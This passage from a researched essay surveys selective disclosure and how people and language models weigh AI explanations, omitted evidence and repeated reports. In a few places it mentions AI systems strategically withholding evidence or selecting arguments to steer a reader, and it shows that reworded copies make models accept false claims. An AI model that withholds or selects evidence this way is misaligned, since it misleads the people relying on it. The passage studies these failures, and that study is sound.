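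Two groups are silent. Half of all sellers know nothing, and their products have an average quality of 1/2. A further share of t/2 know that their quality is below t, and theirs average t/2. The average for all silent sellers is therefore

t = [(1/2)(1/2) + (t/2)(t/2)] / (1/2 + t/2) = (1 + t²) / [2(1 + t)].

This simplifies to t² + 2t − 1 = 0, so t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Informed sellers withhold any quality below that threshold. They can pass as uninformed because about 71 percent of silent sellers don't know their quality. The threshold falls slowly as more sellers become informed. It is 0.24 when 90 percent of sellers know their quality and 0.09 when 99 percent do.

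Skeptical buyers can't tell sellers who have no evidence from sellers who are withholding it, but their estimates are right on average. Naive buyers, who think silence means nothing, expect a silent seller's product to have a quality of 0.5. Sellers then withhold any evidence that quality is below 0.5, so the products of silent sellers have an average quality of 0.42.

If Dan thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that Carol tested the product, her silence lowers his estimate from 75 to 70 percent, not to 57. People who read a rationale are often similarly unsure what evidence the writer had. A doctor's colleague may not know which questions the doctor asked the patient, and so can't tell whether an answer was left out of the notes.

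### A few facts out of many

A short rationale has to leave out most of what the writer knows, so the reader can't treat every omission as a bad sign. In Milgrom's analysis of this case, a writer with N facts and room for K shows the K most favorable, and a rational reader assumes that the missing facts are no better than the worst one shown.

Suppose that options A and B are equally likely to be better, and that each fact favors the better one 70 percent of the time. A writer who wants the reader to choose A can show only one fact, and picks one that favors A if there is one. With three facts to choose from, the writer can find one that favors A 97 percent of the time if A is better (1 − 0.3³) and 66 percent of the time if B is better (1 − 0.7³). Showing a fact that favors A therefore raises the chance that A is better only to 0.97/(0.97 + 0.66), or 60 percent. The last column of the table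 gives the correlation between the reader's estimate and the truth, which is 0 if the reader learns nothing and 1 if the reader learns everything.

| Facts the writer has | Chance of A after a fact for A | Chance of A if the writer has none to show | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 percent | 30 percent | 0.40 |
| 2 | 64 percent | 16 percent | 0.44 |
| 3 | 60 percent | 7 percent | 0.41 |
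| 5 | 55 percent | 1 percent | 0.30 |
| 10 | 51 percent | under 0.1 percent | 0.12 |

A writer with ten facts to choose from can almost always find one that supports A, so the reader learns almost nothing from seeing it. But the reader learns slightly more from a writer with two facts to choose from than from a writer with only one. A fact for A is weaker evidence when the writer has two, but failing to produce one is much stronger evidence for B. Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty showed in 1990 that giving the writer more choice can increase or reduce what the reader learns. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to longer messages and more kinds of facts.

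Selection can help the reader much more when the evidence consists of measurements. Suppose each measurement equals the true value plus an error from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a researcher takes ten measurements but reports only the highest. The reported measurement will be 1.54 too high on average, but its standard deviation is only 0.59. A reader who knows all this can subtract 1.54 and get an estimate about as precise as the average of three random measurements. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, prove that selection always helps the reader when errors follow a bell curve, and give the condition under which it always does harm. They noted in a 2017 version that selection can do harm when extreme values are common.

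The benefit depends on the reader knowing about the selection. A reader who mistakes the highest of ten measurements for a random one will overestimate by 1.54 on average. Most written reasons are also more like the facts in the table than like measurements, because a reason can look only so good, and someone with enough material can usually find one that looks good.

### How skeptical people are

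Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested unraveling in a simple laboratory game and found that it did not happen. Senders revealed good information and withheld bad information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected readers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many readers were not skeptical enough about silence unless they received repeated feedback.

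In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders revealed more bad news when they could disclose two facts instead of one, because they thought that disclosing only one would make readers suspicious. The readers did not become more suspicious.

A reader might fail to allow for missing evidence because the correction is hard to calculate or because they never think to make it. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tried to find out which. Participants estimated the average of six numbers that a computer had drawn from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them the other numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess and held back most or all of the rest. Participants had to pass a test on this rule before they started.

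In one task, people typically saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so a reader should have counted each as 70 and answered 110. People who saw a 70 on the screen in place of each missing number answered 110 on average, while those who had to think of the missing numbers themselves averaged 119. In this and two similar versions of the experiment, about a third of participants allowed for the missing numbers more or less correctly, and almost a quarter ignored them completely.

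Most of Enke's evidence suggests that people did not think of the missing numbers. An on-screen reminder of these numbers cut the error by about half. People also made larger errors when the visible numbers were harder to average, although the missing ones were no harder to infer. A long and complicated rationale may likewise keep readers too busy to consider what it leaves out. Telling people the right answer after each round did not reduce the error, perhaps because the answer alone does not show where they went wrong.

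People make similar mistakes when they learn from others' results. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong evidence of selection neglect in an investment game. The neglect was worse when the other players were more sophisticated.

Farina and colleagues' experiment, with 414 students, most closely resembles a short written rationale. An urn was equally likely to be red or yellow and contained balls with the letters A to D. The letter A was on 45 percent of the balls in a red urn and 10 percent of those in a yellow one. The sender saw the urn's color, drew some balls and chose which of them, if any, to show to a reader. The reader then estimated the chance that the urn was red. Senders earned more for higher estimates, and readers earned more for accurate ones. Both knew how many balls the sender had drawn and how many the sender could show.

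When senders could show every ball they had drawn, they showed only about two thirds of them. When they had more balls than they could show, they showed almost as many as they were allowed to and picked the best ones. Readers were aware of this. After seeing a single A, they put the chance of a red urn at 82 percent if the sender had drawn one ball and at 64 percent if the sender had drawn 50. The first figure is exactly right. The correct second figure would be about 50 percent if every sender showed their best ball, because a sender who draws 50 balls from a yellow urn almost always gets at least one A.

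Some senders did not take advantage of this. When they had 50 balls and could show three, 17 percent regularly avoided showing good balls from a yellow urn, even though this cost them money. Farina and colleagues call these senders deception averse. Because of them, an A was still informative, but less so than readers assumed. The table shows how many percentage points too high readers' estimates were on average, and how strongly those estimates correlated with the truth compared with a perfect reader's.

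| Balls the sender could show | Average overestimate | Perfect reader's correlation | Actual readers' correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 6.6 points | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 of 10 | 11.7 points | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 of 50 | 10.0 points | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 of 3 | 5.2 points | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 of 10 | 5.3 points | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 of 50 | 12.1 points | 0.39 | 0.15 |

Readers who saw three of 50 balls would have done better to ignore them and always answer 50 percent. Their pay depended on the squared error of their estimates, which is 0.25 for a constant answer of 50 percent. Estimates that are 12 points too high and have a correlation of 0.15 with the truth have an average squared error of at least 0.25 × (1 − 0.15²) + 0.12², or about 0.26. Readers trusted the balls so much that the added error outweighed the useful information in them. They did this even though they had already played at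 least 15 rounds and had been shown every ball the sender drew at the end of each one.

A mix of skeptical readers and readers who take everything at face value could explain these errors, and would fit the two types of people in Enke's experiment. What the reader asks for also matters. With ten balls, letting senders show three instead of one raised the actual correlation from 0.26 to 0.62, but with 50 balls it did not help. Requiring senders to use all their space would achieve little, because senders with many facts already fill it with their best ones.

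### Language models as writers and readers

Few researchers have tested whether language models allow for evidence that an interested party has left out, though some have tested related abilities. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that models responded to incomplete evidence much as they did to complete evidence, though their confidence rose less. That is reasonable if the rest is missing by chance, but not if someone removed it because it was unfavorable.

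*AbsenceBench* gave language models a document and a copy with parts removed, and asked what was missing. In the scores reproduced by Willison (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 71 percent, but only 31 percent on changes to computer code. The models tested are now old. The task should also be easier than noticing what a rationale leaves out, because the reader of a rationale has no full version to compare it with.

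In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had language models act as the court in criminal trials from London's Old Bailey. The models saw the evidence in three batches, with either the prosecution's or the defense's best evidence first. The larger models' beliefs matched the predictions of Bayes' rule moderately well. But the models eventually saw all the evidence, so they never had to allow for anything left out.

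Models can also be too suspicious. In the game in *Four Bridges* (2026), one agent knows which room is deadly and can warn three others. In the 79 games where the informed agent was honest, many of the others expressed doubt about the warnings, including 84 percent of those run on Claude Opus 5. Of the agents that expressed doubt, 44 percent entered the deadly room, compared with 21 percent of the rest. The warnings came without proof, so the game did not test unraveling, but the results suggest that making a model more suspicious in general could lead it to disregard good information.

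*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) considers the opposite combination, a very capable AI system that selects evidence for a person who doesn't allow for the selection. The model assumes that the system can find evidence for any claim. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of the claim it supports by e (about 2.7) if the claim is false and by e^(1 + λ) if it is true, where λ measures how much easier the truth is to support. If one system defends the truth and another a falsehood, their arguments mostly cancel, and each exchange multiplies the odds of the truth over the falsehood by e^λ. The person therefore moves toward the truth if λ is positive, but away from it if the truth is harder to support, which makes λ negative.

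### Omissions the writer does not know about

In the theory of disclosure, senders know what they are leaving out, but in post-hoc rationalization they often do not. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a classification of deception by language models, separates strategic withholding from omissions that serve no goal, such as missing context. The shoppers in the stockings study made the second kind of omission, leaving out the effect of position on their choice because they did not know about it.

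In such cases, a skeptical reader can't work out what was omitted by thinking about the writer's motives. Dan learned something from Carol's silence because she would have reported a good result. None of the shoppers mentioned position, whether or not it had affected them, so their silence about it is no evidence either way. Rewarding them for honesty or demanding a complete list of reasons would not help. The deception-averse senders could avoid misleading readers only because they knew the color of the urn, whereas the shoppers did not know whether position had affected them.

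Skepticism still helps in part, because people who rationalize look for reasons that support their decision, so the reader knows which way the reasons are biased. But how much to discount them depends on how many other facts the writer passed over, and the writer may not remember. In the earlier example, one fact for A means a 70 percent chance that A is better if the writer had no other facts, and 51 percent if the writer had ten to choose from. A reader who considers these two cases equally likely should estimate 57 percent.

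The reader may also suspect the wrong omission. The doctor who based a diagnosis on a resemblance to an earlier patient, then wrote a textbook argument for it, may have left out no contrary test results. A colleague who assumes that some were left out will trust the argument too little and still won't know about the resemblance, which could be a valuable clue or a coincidence. To detect the resemblance's influence, someone would have to show the doctor similar cases with and without it, as in the hint test for language models.

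## Whether people can tell good AI explanations from bad ones

When an AI system gives people an answer and an explanation, they have to decide whether to accept the answer. A doctor faces a similar choice about a colleague's diagnosis, and can examine the patient even without finding out what led the colleague to it. Researchers say that people rely on an AI system appropriately if they accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones, and studies measure the two separately.

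They do so because an explanation can make people more likely to follow an AI system's answers, both right and wrong. Suppose explanations make people 15 percentage points more likely to follow the system's advice on yes-or-no questions, whether it is right or wrong. The table uses invented numbers to show how this changes their accuracy.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
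| Right answers that people follow | 60 percent | 75 percent |
| Wrong answers that people follow | 40 percent | 55 percent |
| People's accuracy if the AI is right 80 percent of the time | 60 percent | 69 percent |
| People's accuracy if the AI is right 50 percent of the time | 60 percent | 60 percent |
| People's accuracy if the AI is right 40 percent of the time | 60 percent | 57 percent |

People follow right answers 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones in both columns, so the explanations do not help them tell the two apart. People's accuracy still rises when the AI is right 80 percent of the time, but they would do better by always following it.

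Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object that this way of defining appropriate reliance depends on luck. If an AI system is right 99.999 percent of the time and a person 60 percent, it makes sense to follow the system even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. They would instead call reliance appropriate when people follow whichever of the two they can expect to do better. That is a fairer way to judge a single decision, but over many decisions, the gap between how often people follow the AI when it is right and when it is wrong still shows whether they can tell right answers from wrong ones.

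### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In many early studies, explanations made people more accurate, but the AI was so much better than the people that any increase in trust would have helped. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) removed this advantage by choosing questions on which the AI did about as well as people. Its 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, the AI was right 84 percent of the time and people working alone 82 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89 percent, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people less accurate when that answer was wrong.

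In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from an AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Some responses included an explanation, some links to three sources, and some both. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

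| What people saw | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2 percent | 78.2 percent |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2 percent | 82.8 percent |
| Answer and sources | 73.4 percent | 68.2 percent |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9 percent | 76.9 percent |

People who saw only the answer agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. The relevant measure is therefore how much explanations and sources changed these rates. Explanations alone raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by about 5, but the difference between these increases was not statistically significant. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. Overall accuracy was also highest with sources alone, at about 53 percent, compared with 48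 percent for explanations alone and 45 percent for the bare answer.

People opened a source only about a quarter of the time. Even those who did usually got the question wrong when Theta was wrong. They answered correctly 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for people who had sources but did not open them. The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, so worse ones might not help at all.

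Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. When Theta was wrong, 65 percent of people wrote a follow-up question if it gave only an answer, compared with 28 percent if it also gave an explanation.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. People agreed with wrong answers 70 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, 83 percent when it was consistent, and 73 percent when there was no explanation. The gap between 70 and 83 percent suggests that people read the explanations critically, but 70 percent is not much lower than the rate with no explanation. The contradictions also arose by chance, and in only three explanations, so something else about those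 questions may have lowered agreement.

### Flawed steps and confident wording

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people one AI moral judgment each and asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. In each case, the AI looked at a picture and a short description of a situation, reasoned step by step and judged the behavior acceptable or unacceptable. Some explanations were sound, but in others the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

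People reported an error in 69 percent of the explanations with a contradiction and 66 percent of those with an invented detail, but only 39 percent of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 16 percent of the sound explanations, so even the 39 percent includes some false alarms. Some people may have thought the missing step was too obvious to state. But missing steps were also the most common flaw in unaltered explanations from six AI models.

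Confident wording made people report fewer errors. Across all the explanations, including sound ones, people reported an error 41 percent of the time when the wording was confident and 50 percent when it was hesitant. The wording hardly affected their agreement with the verdict or their trust in the AI. People who missed an error agreed with the verdict almost as much as people who read a sound explanation, averaging 4.1 and 4.2 on a seven-point scale. Those who reported the error averaged 3.3. Spotting the error may have changed their minds, or people who already disagreed may have looked harder for errors.

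Confidence is only one way to make an explanation more convincing. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. The 320 participants saw the model's prediction and the facts it had been given. Some also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

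Accuracy did not differ significantly among the four groups, although the researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to make people less accurate. People followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The extremely persuasive explanations had less effect, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. People also took longest to decide after reading them.

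People who saw explanations followed GPT-4o more often but were no more accurate, even though it was right about 70 percent of the time. A later, unplanned analysis suggests this was because much of the increase came from following wrong predictions. People with explanations seemed less able to tell good predictions from bad ones.

### Reasoning traces

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) give the strongest recent statement of the third view in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They call common kinds of AI explanation "persuasive but not informative". To test how explanations affect people who can't check the answer themselves, they gave high school graduates eight problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The model DeepSeek-R1 had solved half of them correctly. Participants judged whether each of the model's answers was right and earned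 25 cents for every correct judgment.

The study had five groups of about 25 people. The first saw only the answers. The second also saw the reasoning trace, the model's full chain of thought, and the third saw a summary of it, like those many chatbots show. The fourth read an argument that the answer was right, and the fifth read arguments for and against it. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote these arguments after seeing the answer.

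| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4 percent | 54.2 percent | 6 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0 percent | 54.0 percent | 21 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 percent | 51.0 percent | 15 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 percent | 58.0 percent | 16 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 percent | 46.9 percent | 21 points |

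The gap was larger with every kind of explanation than with the answer alone, so these figures don't support the claim that the explanations were uninformative. People who saw the reasoning trace accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. Palod and colleagues' own measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was 47 percent with no explanation and between 41 and 44 percent with one.

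The figures don't establish whether people learned anything from the explanations, and finding out would take a larger study. Each percentage comes from only about 100 judgments, so a difference of less than about 19 points between two gaps could easily be due to chance. None of the explanations increased the gap by that much.

Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83 percent of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards, but for only 57 percent of the actual reasoning traces. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87 percent of the answers and judged 56 percent correctly. When they did not, they accepted 36 percent and judged 67 percent correctly. Their sense of understanding the AI was therefore a poor guide to how it had reached its answer and to whether the answer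 was right.

### When an explanation makes the answer easier to check

Explanations can help in some tasks. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of getting it right, so an explanation should reduce blind trust only if it saves them a lot of work. They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits, where an AI suggested the correct exit 80 percent of the time. Half of the 340 participants saw only the suggestion, and the other half also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

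On small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted path did not clearly change how often people accepted wrong suggestions. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate. Checking a path for walls is much less work than solving a maze of that size. Another 170 people received the path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". The list contained the same information as the highlighted path, but it helped no more than the suggestion alone because the directions took so much effort to follow.

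Fok and Weld generalize from results like these, arguing that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. An explanation can do this without being faithful, as a valid proof can. A complete list of the numbers inside a statistical model may be perfectly faithful, but nobody can use it to check a prediction. Highlighting the words that led an AI to call a film review positive doesn't help much either, because a review that begins with praise can end by calling the film terrible.

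They support the theory with a table of 29 earlier results. They judged that the explanation let people verify the answer in five of these, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This also happened in three of the other 24, but in those three it happened without explanations too.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld knew the results when they classified the explanations, and some of their classifications are debatable. For example, they count the written arguments about law school admission test questions in Bansal's study as impossible to verify, but count interactive arguments about other multiple-choice questions as verifiable. The maze experiments are better evidence because the researchers themselves varied how much effort checking took.

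The theory explains several later results. Nobody could use facts such as study time and absences to verify whether a student had passed, and explanations did not make predictions about passing more useful. People can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, but to notice a missing step they have to work out what should have been there. The theory also fits the experiment in which people explained financial questions to one another. Explanations helped most on a question that listeners could check with arithmetic.

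It fits less well with the exam problems, which Palod and colleagues chose because people could not check the answers. If the larger gaps in that study are real, explanations can also help in other ways. For example, an argument for a wrong answer might look weaker. But some participants thought they could have solved a problem with more time, so they may have been able to check parts of the reasoning.

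### Explanations alongside the evidence

The theory suggests giving people the evidence as well as the explanation. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdicts on eight claims or do more research. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had based each verdict on, without leaving the page. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. The explanations referred to specific passages in the documents.

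People who saw no explanation followed 73 percent of the AI's right verdicts and 36 percent of its wrong ones. With an explanation of the verdict, they followed 76 percent of the right ones and 39 percent of the wrong ones. With an explanation of the AI's certainty, they followed 71 and 32 percent. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the explanations did not clearly help or harm people's decisions.

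The explanations changed how much people read. Without an explanation, 83 percent of people opened all the documents, compared with 55 and 57 percent in the other two groups. Explanations may therefore have saved people some work without making them less accurate. This benefit could become a danger if an explanation misrepresents a document that people no longer open.

Everyone could open the documents, so the experiment can't show whether access to them prevented the explanations from doing harm. People could also easily reject a verdict by asking for more research, without deciding whether the claim was true, whereas participants in Kim's experiment had to commit to an answer.

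### Arguments for both sides

Fok and Weld suggest a variation on the maze task in which people choose the exit with the shortest path. They predict that highlighting the path to the AI's chosen exit would not help much, but that highlighting the shortest path to every exit would, because people could then compare them. The same idea might work for arguments. If a model also presents the case against its answer, people can compare the two sides and may learn facts that a one-sided argument leaves out.

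In Bansal's study, explaining the AI's two most likely answers made people no more accurate than explaining only the first. When the AI explained the second answer only if its confidence in the first was low, people followed these low-confidence answers less often, but their accuracy did not improve. To benefit from doubting the AI, they also had to find the right answer themselves.

In the study of exam problems, people who read arguments for and against an answer accepted the fewest wrong answers, but they and the people who read the reasoning trace were both 60 percent accurate overall. Compared with the trace readers, they accepted wrong answers and right answers less often, by about 7 percentage points each. If this difference is real, two-sided explanations are better when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as it might in medicine.

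Parrish and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested debate, in which different speakers argue for each side. People who knew a long text wrote one argument for a right answer and one for a wrong answer to a question about it. Other people, who had not read the whole text, were no more accurate after reading both arguments, but reading selected excerpts from the text did help.

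*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reports better results with language models. Two models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it over several rounds. They could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges who could not read the story chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for people who saw neither the story nor a debate. Judges were less accurate when they heard from only one model, which might be arguing for the wrong answer.

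Judges could rely on the genuine quotations without trusting either model, which fits Fok and Weld's theory. The models also had information that the judges lacked, which is unusual in experiments on AI explanations.

When models argue against each other, each can also strengthen its case by pointing out what the other has left out. When a single model writes both sides, as in the study of exam problems, any fact it overlooks will be missing from both. Two copies of the same model could have the same problem, because they are likely to overlook the same things.

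## Whether repeated arguments are counted as new evidence

Two copies of a model that miss the same things may also produce the same argument in different words. A reader who treats the two versions as separate findings counts one piece of evidence twice, an error called persuasion bias. People also do this with one another, and economists have worked out how it affects opinions in a group that keeps talking.

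### Persuasion bias

DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, assume that everyone in a group makes this error. In the simplest version of such a model, everyone starts with their own estimate of some quantity. In each round, people hear the current estimates of certain others and average these with their own. If x_i(t) is person i's estimate in round t and T_ij is the weight that i gives to j, the rule is

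x_i(t + 1) = sum over j of T_ij × x_j(t),

where each person's weights add up to 1. Economists also call this DeGroot learning, after the statistician Morris DeGroot. Averaging makes sense in the first round, when each estimate reflects separate evidence. The mistake is to continue in the same way, because from the second round on, the estimates people hear include evidence they have already counted.

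If everyone hears everyone else at least indirectly, the group converges on the consensus

sum over i of w_i × x_i(0), where w_j = sum over i of w_i × T_ij.

The weights w add up to 1 and measure each person's influence. The second equation means that people have influence if influential people listen to them, so influence depends on a person's place in the network as well as the quality of their evidence.

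Suppose a manager hears two employees, who hear only the manager. Everyone gives equal weight to their own estimate and each one they hear. The manager gives each estimate a weight of 1/3, while each employee gives 1/2 to the manager's and 1/2 to their own. If m is the manager's influence and e is each employee's, then e = m/3 + e/2, so e is two thirds of m. The manager therefore has 3/7 of the influence and each employee has 2/7. If their evidence was equally good, all three people should have 1/3 each.

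The table shows what happens if they start with estimates of 130, 100 and 70, which average 100.

| Round | Manager | First employee | Second employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 130 | 100 | 70 |
| 1 | 100 | 115 | 100 |
| 2 | 105 | 107.5 | 100 |
| 3 | 104.2 | 106.3 | 102.5 |
| Eventually | 104.3 | 104.3 | 104.3 |

After one round, the manager has the best possible estimate but then abandons it on hearing the first employee's 115, half of which comes from the manager's own 130.

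The loss is small in a group of three, where the average squared error of the consensus is only 4 percent larger than it should be, but it grows quickly with group size. With 100 employees, the manager still has 34 percent of the influence, and the consensus of all 101 people is only about as accurate as the average of eight or nine independent estimates.

### How reasons can reveal or hide a common source

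The manager could avoid the mistake by asking the first employee for a reason. If the employee says that half of the 115 comes from what the manager said earlier, the manager can ignore that half. If everyone passes on the original estimates and says whose they are, all three people know all three numbers after two rounds and settle on 100.

But reasons can also make one source look like several. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) describes three analysts who predict that a firm will default. One has read its audited accounts, one has payment data from its banks, and one has interviewed its suppliers. Three other analysts make the same prediction with different, detailed arguments, but all three relied on the same credit-rating report. A client who reads only the arguments may find both groups equally convincing. Bara proves that no method based only on the content of reports can always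 tell copies from independent evidence, since people with separate evidence may also write identical reports.

A reader who doesn't know whether two people judged independently or one copied the other should settle on an estimate between those two cases. Suppose two people both favor option A, each has a signal that is right 70 percent of the time, and there was an even chance that the second would copy the first. The chance that A is better is then 75 percent, compared with 84 percent if they were certainly independent and 70 percent if one certainly copied the other. The estimate is closer to 70 percent because copies always agree, so the agreement raises the chance of copying from 50 to 63 percent.

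Post-hoc rationalization makes it harder to see that several people's choices have a common source. Suppose Bob and Carol adopt a product because Ann did, but Bob later credits its price and Carol its design. If Dan saw only the three choices, he might suspect copying, but the different reasons make copying look unlikely. Bob may be right about the price, and Dan can take it into account if he checks it. But Dan should not treat Bob's adoption as evidence that the price, or anything else about the product, persuaded someone who was judging independently.

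### Experiments on people

*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested whether people correct for overlap when they know exactly where it comes from. Four computers each produced an independent estimate of an unknown number. Some participants saw all four estimates. Others saw computer A's estimate and three averages, each combining A's estimate with that of one other computer. For example, if A's estimate is 100 and the others are all 60, these participants see 100, 80, 80 and 80. They can work out the original estimates, which average 70, but someone who treats the four numbers as independent will answer 85.

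Enke and Zimmermann scored each person's answers from 0, for a full correction, to 1, for none. The median was 0.68 among the 47 people who saw overlapping messages and 0.05 among the 47 who saw the original estimates. In the example, a score of 0.68 means an answer of about 80. The median was still 0.65 when higher stakes nearly doubled average earnings, but it was 0 in a simpler version of the task.

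Most participants could do the arithmetic, and drawing their attention to the overlap changed their answers substantially. This resembles Enke's later finding that people often don't think of missing numbers until something reminds them. An earlier version of the study also included an experimental asset market, in which Enke and Zimmermann found that neglecting the overlap made individual traders too optimistic or too pessimistic and affected the market as a whole.

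People also overlook shared sources when they read ordinary text. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Yousif, Aboody and Keil had people read several articles that reached the same conclusion. People were as confident in the conclusion when the articles all relied on one primary source as when each had its own, even right after saying that independent sources would be more believable.

In *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (2020), Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri studied groups of seven people who knew how their network was connected. Each person had one private clue about which of two possibilities was true, then guessed repeatedly, seeing their neighbors' previous guesses each time. The researchers estimate that 10 percent of 665 Indian villagers and 50 percent of 350 Mexican university students reasoned in a Bayesian way. The rest followed the majority of the guesses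 around them. A cluster of such people with more connections to one another than to outsiders can agree on a wrong answer and never change it, because each of them keeps seeing the others repeat it.

These participants exchanged guesses without reasons. To avoid double counting, they had to work out from the network who could have influenced whom, which is difficult even in a group of seven. People in a real conversation can say who told them something. In *Treasure Hunt*, Mobius, Phan and Szeidl (2015) gave noisy clues to members of a real social network and examined whether people double-count a clue that reaches them by several routes or avoid this by remembering and passing on its source, which the researchers call tagging. Once they allowed for clues often getting lost or garbled, the data fitted tagging better.

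The two field studies therefore support different conclusions, and the freedom to name a source may partly explain why. Another reason is probably that clues in the treasure hunt traveled at most two steps, so they had few chances to return to someone who had already counted them.

Repetition can also affect people who know they are hearing the same source. People rate a statement as more accurate if they have heard it even once before, an effect psychologists call illusory truth. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) cites work in which repetition outweighed the credibility of the source. If the cause is familiarity, rather than mistaking repeats for independent evidence, telling people that two reports share a source may not remove the effect.

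### Language models and repeated reports

Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models on conflicting claims about fictional people and places. When a government source and a social media user disagreed, most models favored the government. The researchers then repeated the user's table of facts, crediting the copy to the same user. Every model now favored the user's version, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. Crediting the copy to a second user instead shifted answers by 34 points, while naming two users above a single table shifted them by only 6. The models therefore responded mostly to repeated text and very little to the number of people who supported a claim.

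Rewording can have a stronger effect than exact repetition. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) asked four models whether to believe 80 false claims about invented people. The reports carried the names of different invented news outlets. The table gives the percentage of claims each model accepted.

| What the model saw | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
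|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three identical reports | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Three differently worded reports | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Three identical reports, with a note that they share one source | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |
| Three differently worded reports, with a note that they are rewrites | 57 | 99 | 97 | 36 |

Llama 3.2 and phi4, the two smaller models, treated exact copies as confirmation and largely ignored the notes. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave little weight to exact copies but accepted every claim that came in three wordings. Accepting such claims is reasonable when the sources of the reports aren't given, since different wording is some evidence of separate reporting, but it also lets anyone make a claim look confirmed by paraphrasing it.

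Newer models do much better when the prompt states where each report came from. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) presented fictional disputes in which some speakers had observed the facts and others only relayed an observation. Qwen3.5-27B's choices changed by 2 percentage points when a report was repeated, by 6 when a second speaker relayed it, and by 59 when the second speaker had a separate observation. A separate observation changed GPT-5.4's choices by 75 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42.

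A model may recognize that two reports share a source and still count the second as additional evidence. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 three sets of medical reports in which two publications described the same clinical trial. The model correctly identified which report came from a new trial in all ten attempts at each set. But when it had to weigh the evidence, it gave extra credit to the second publication about the same trial in all five attempts at each set.

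### Counting each source once

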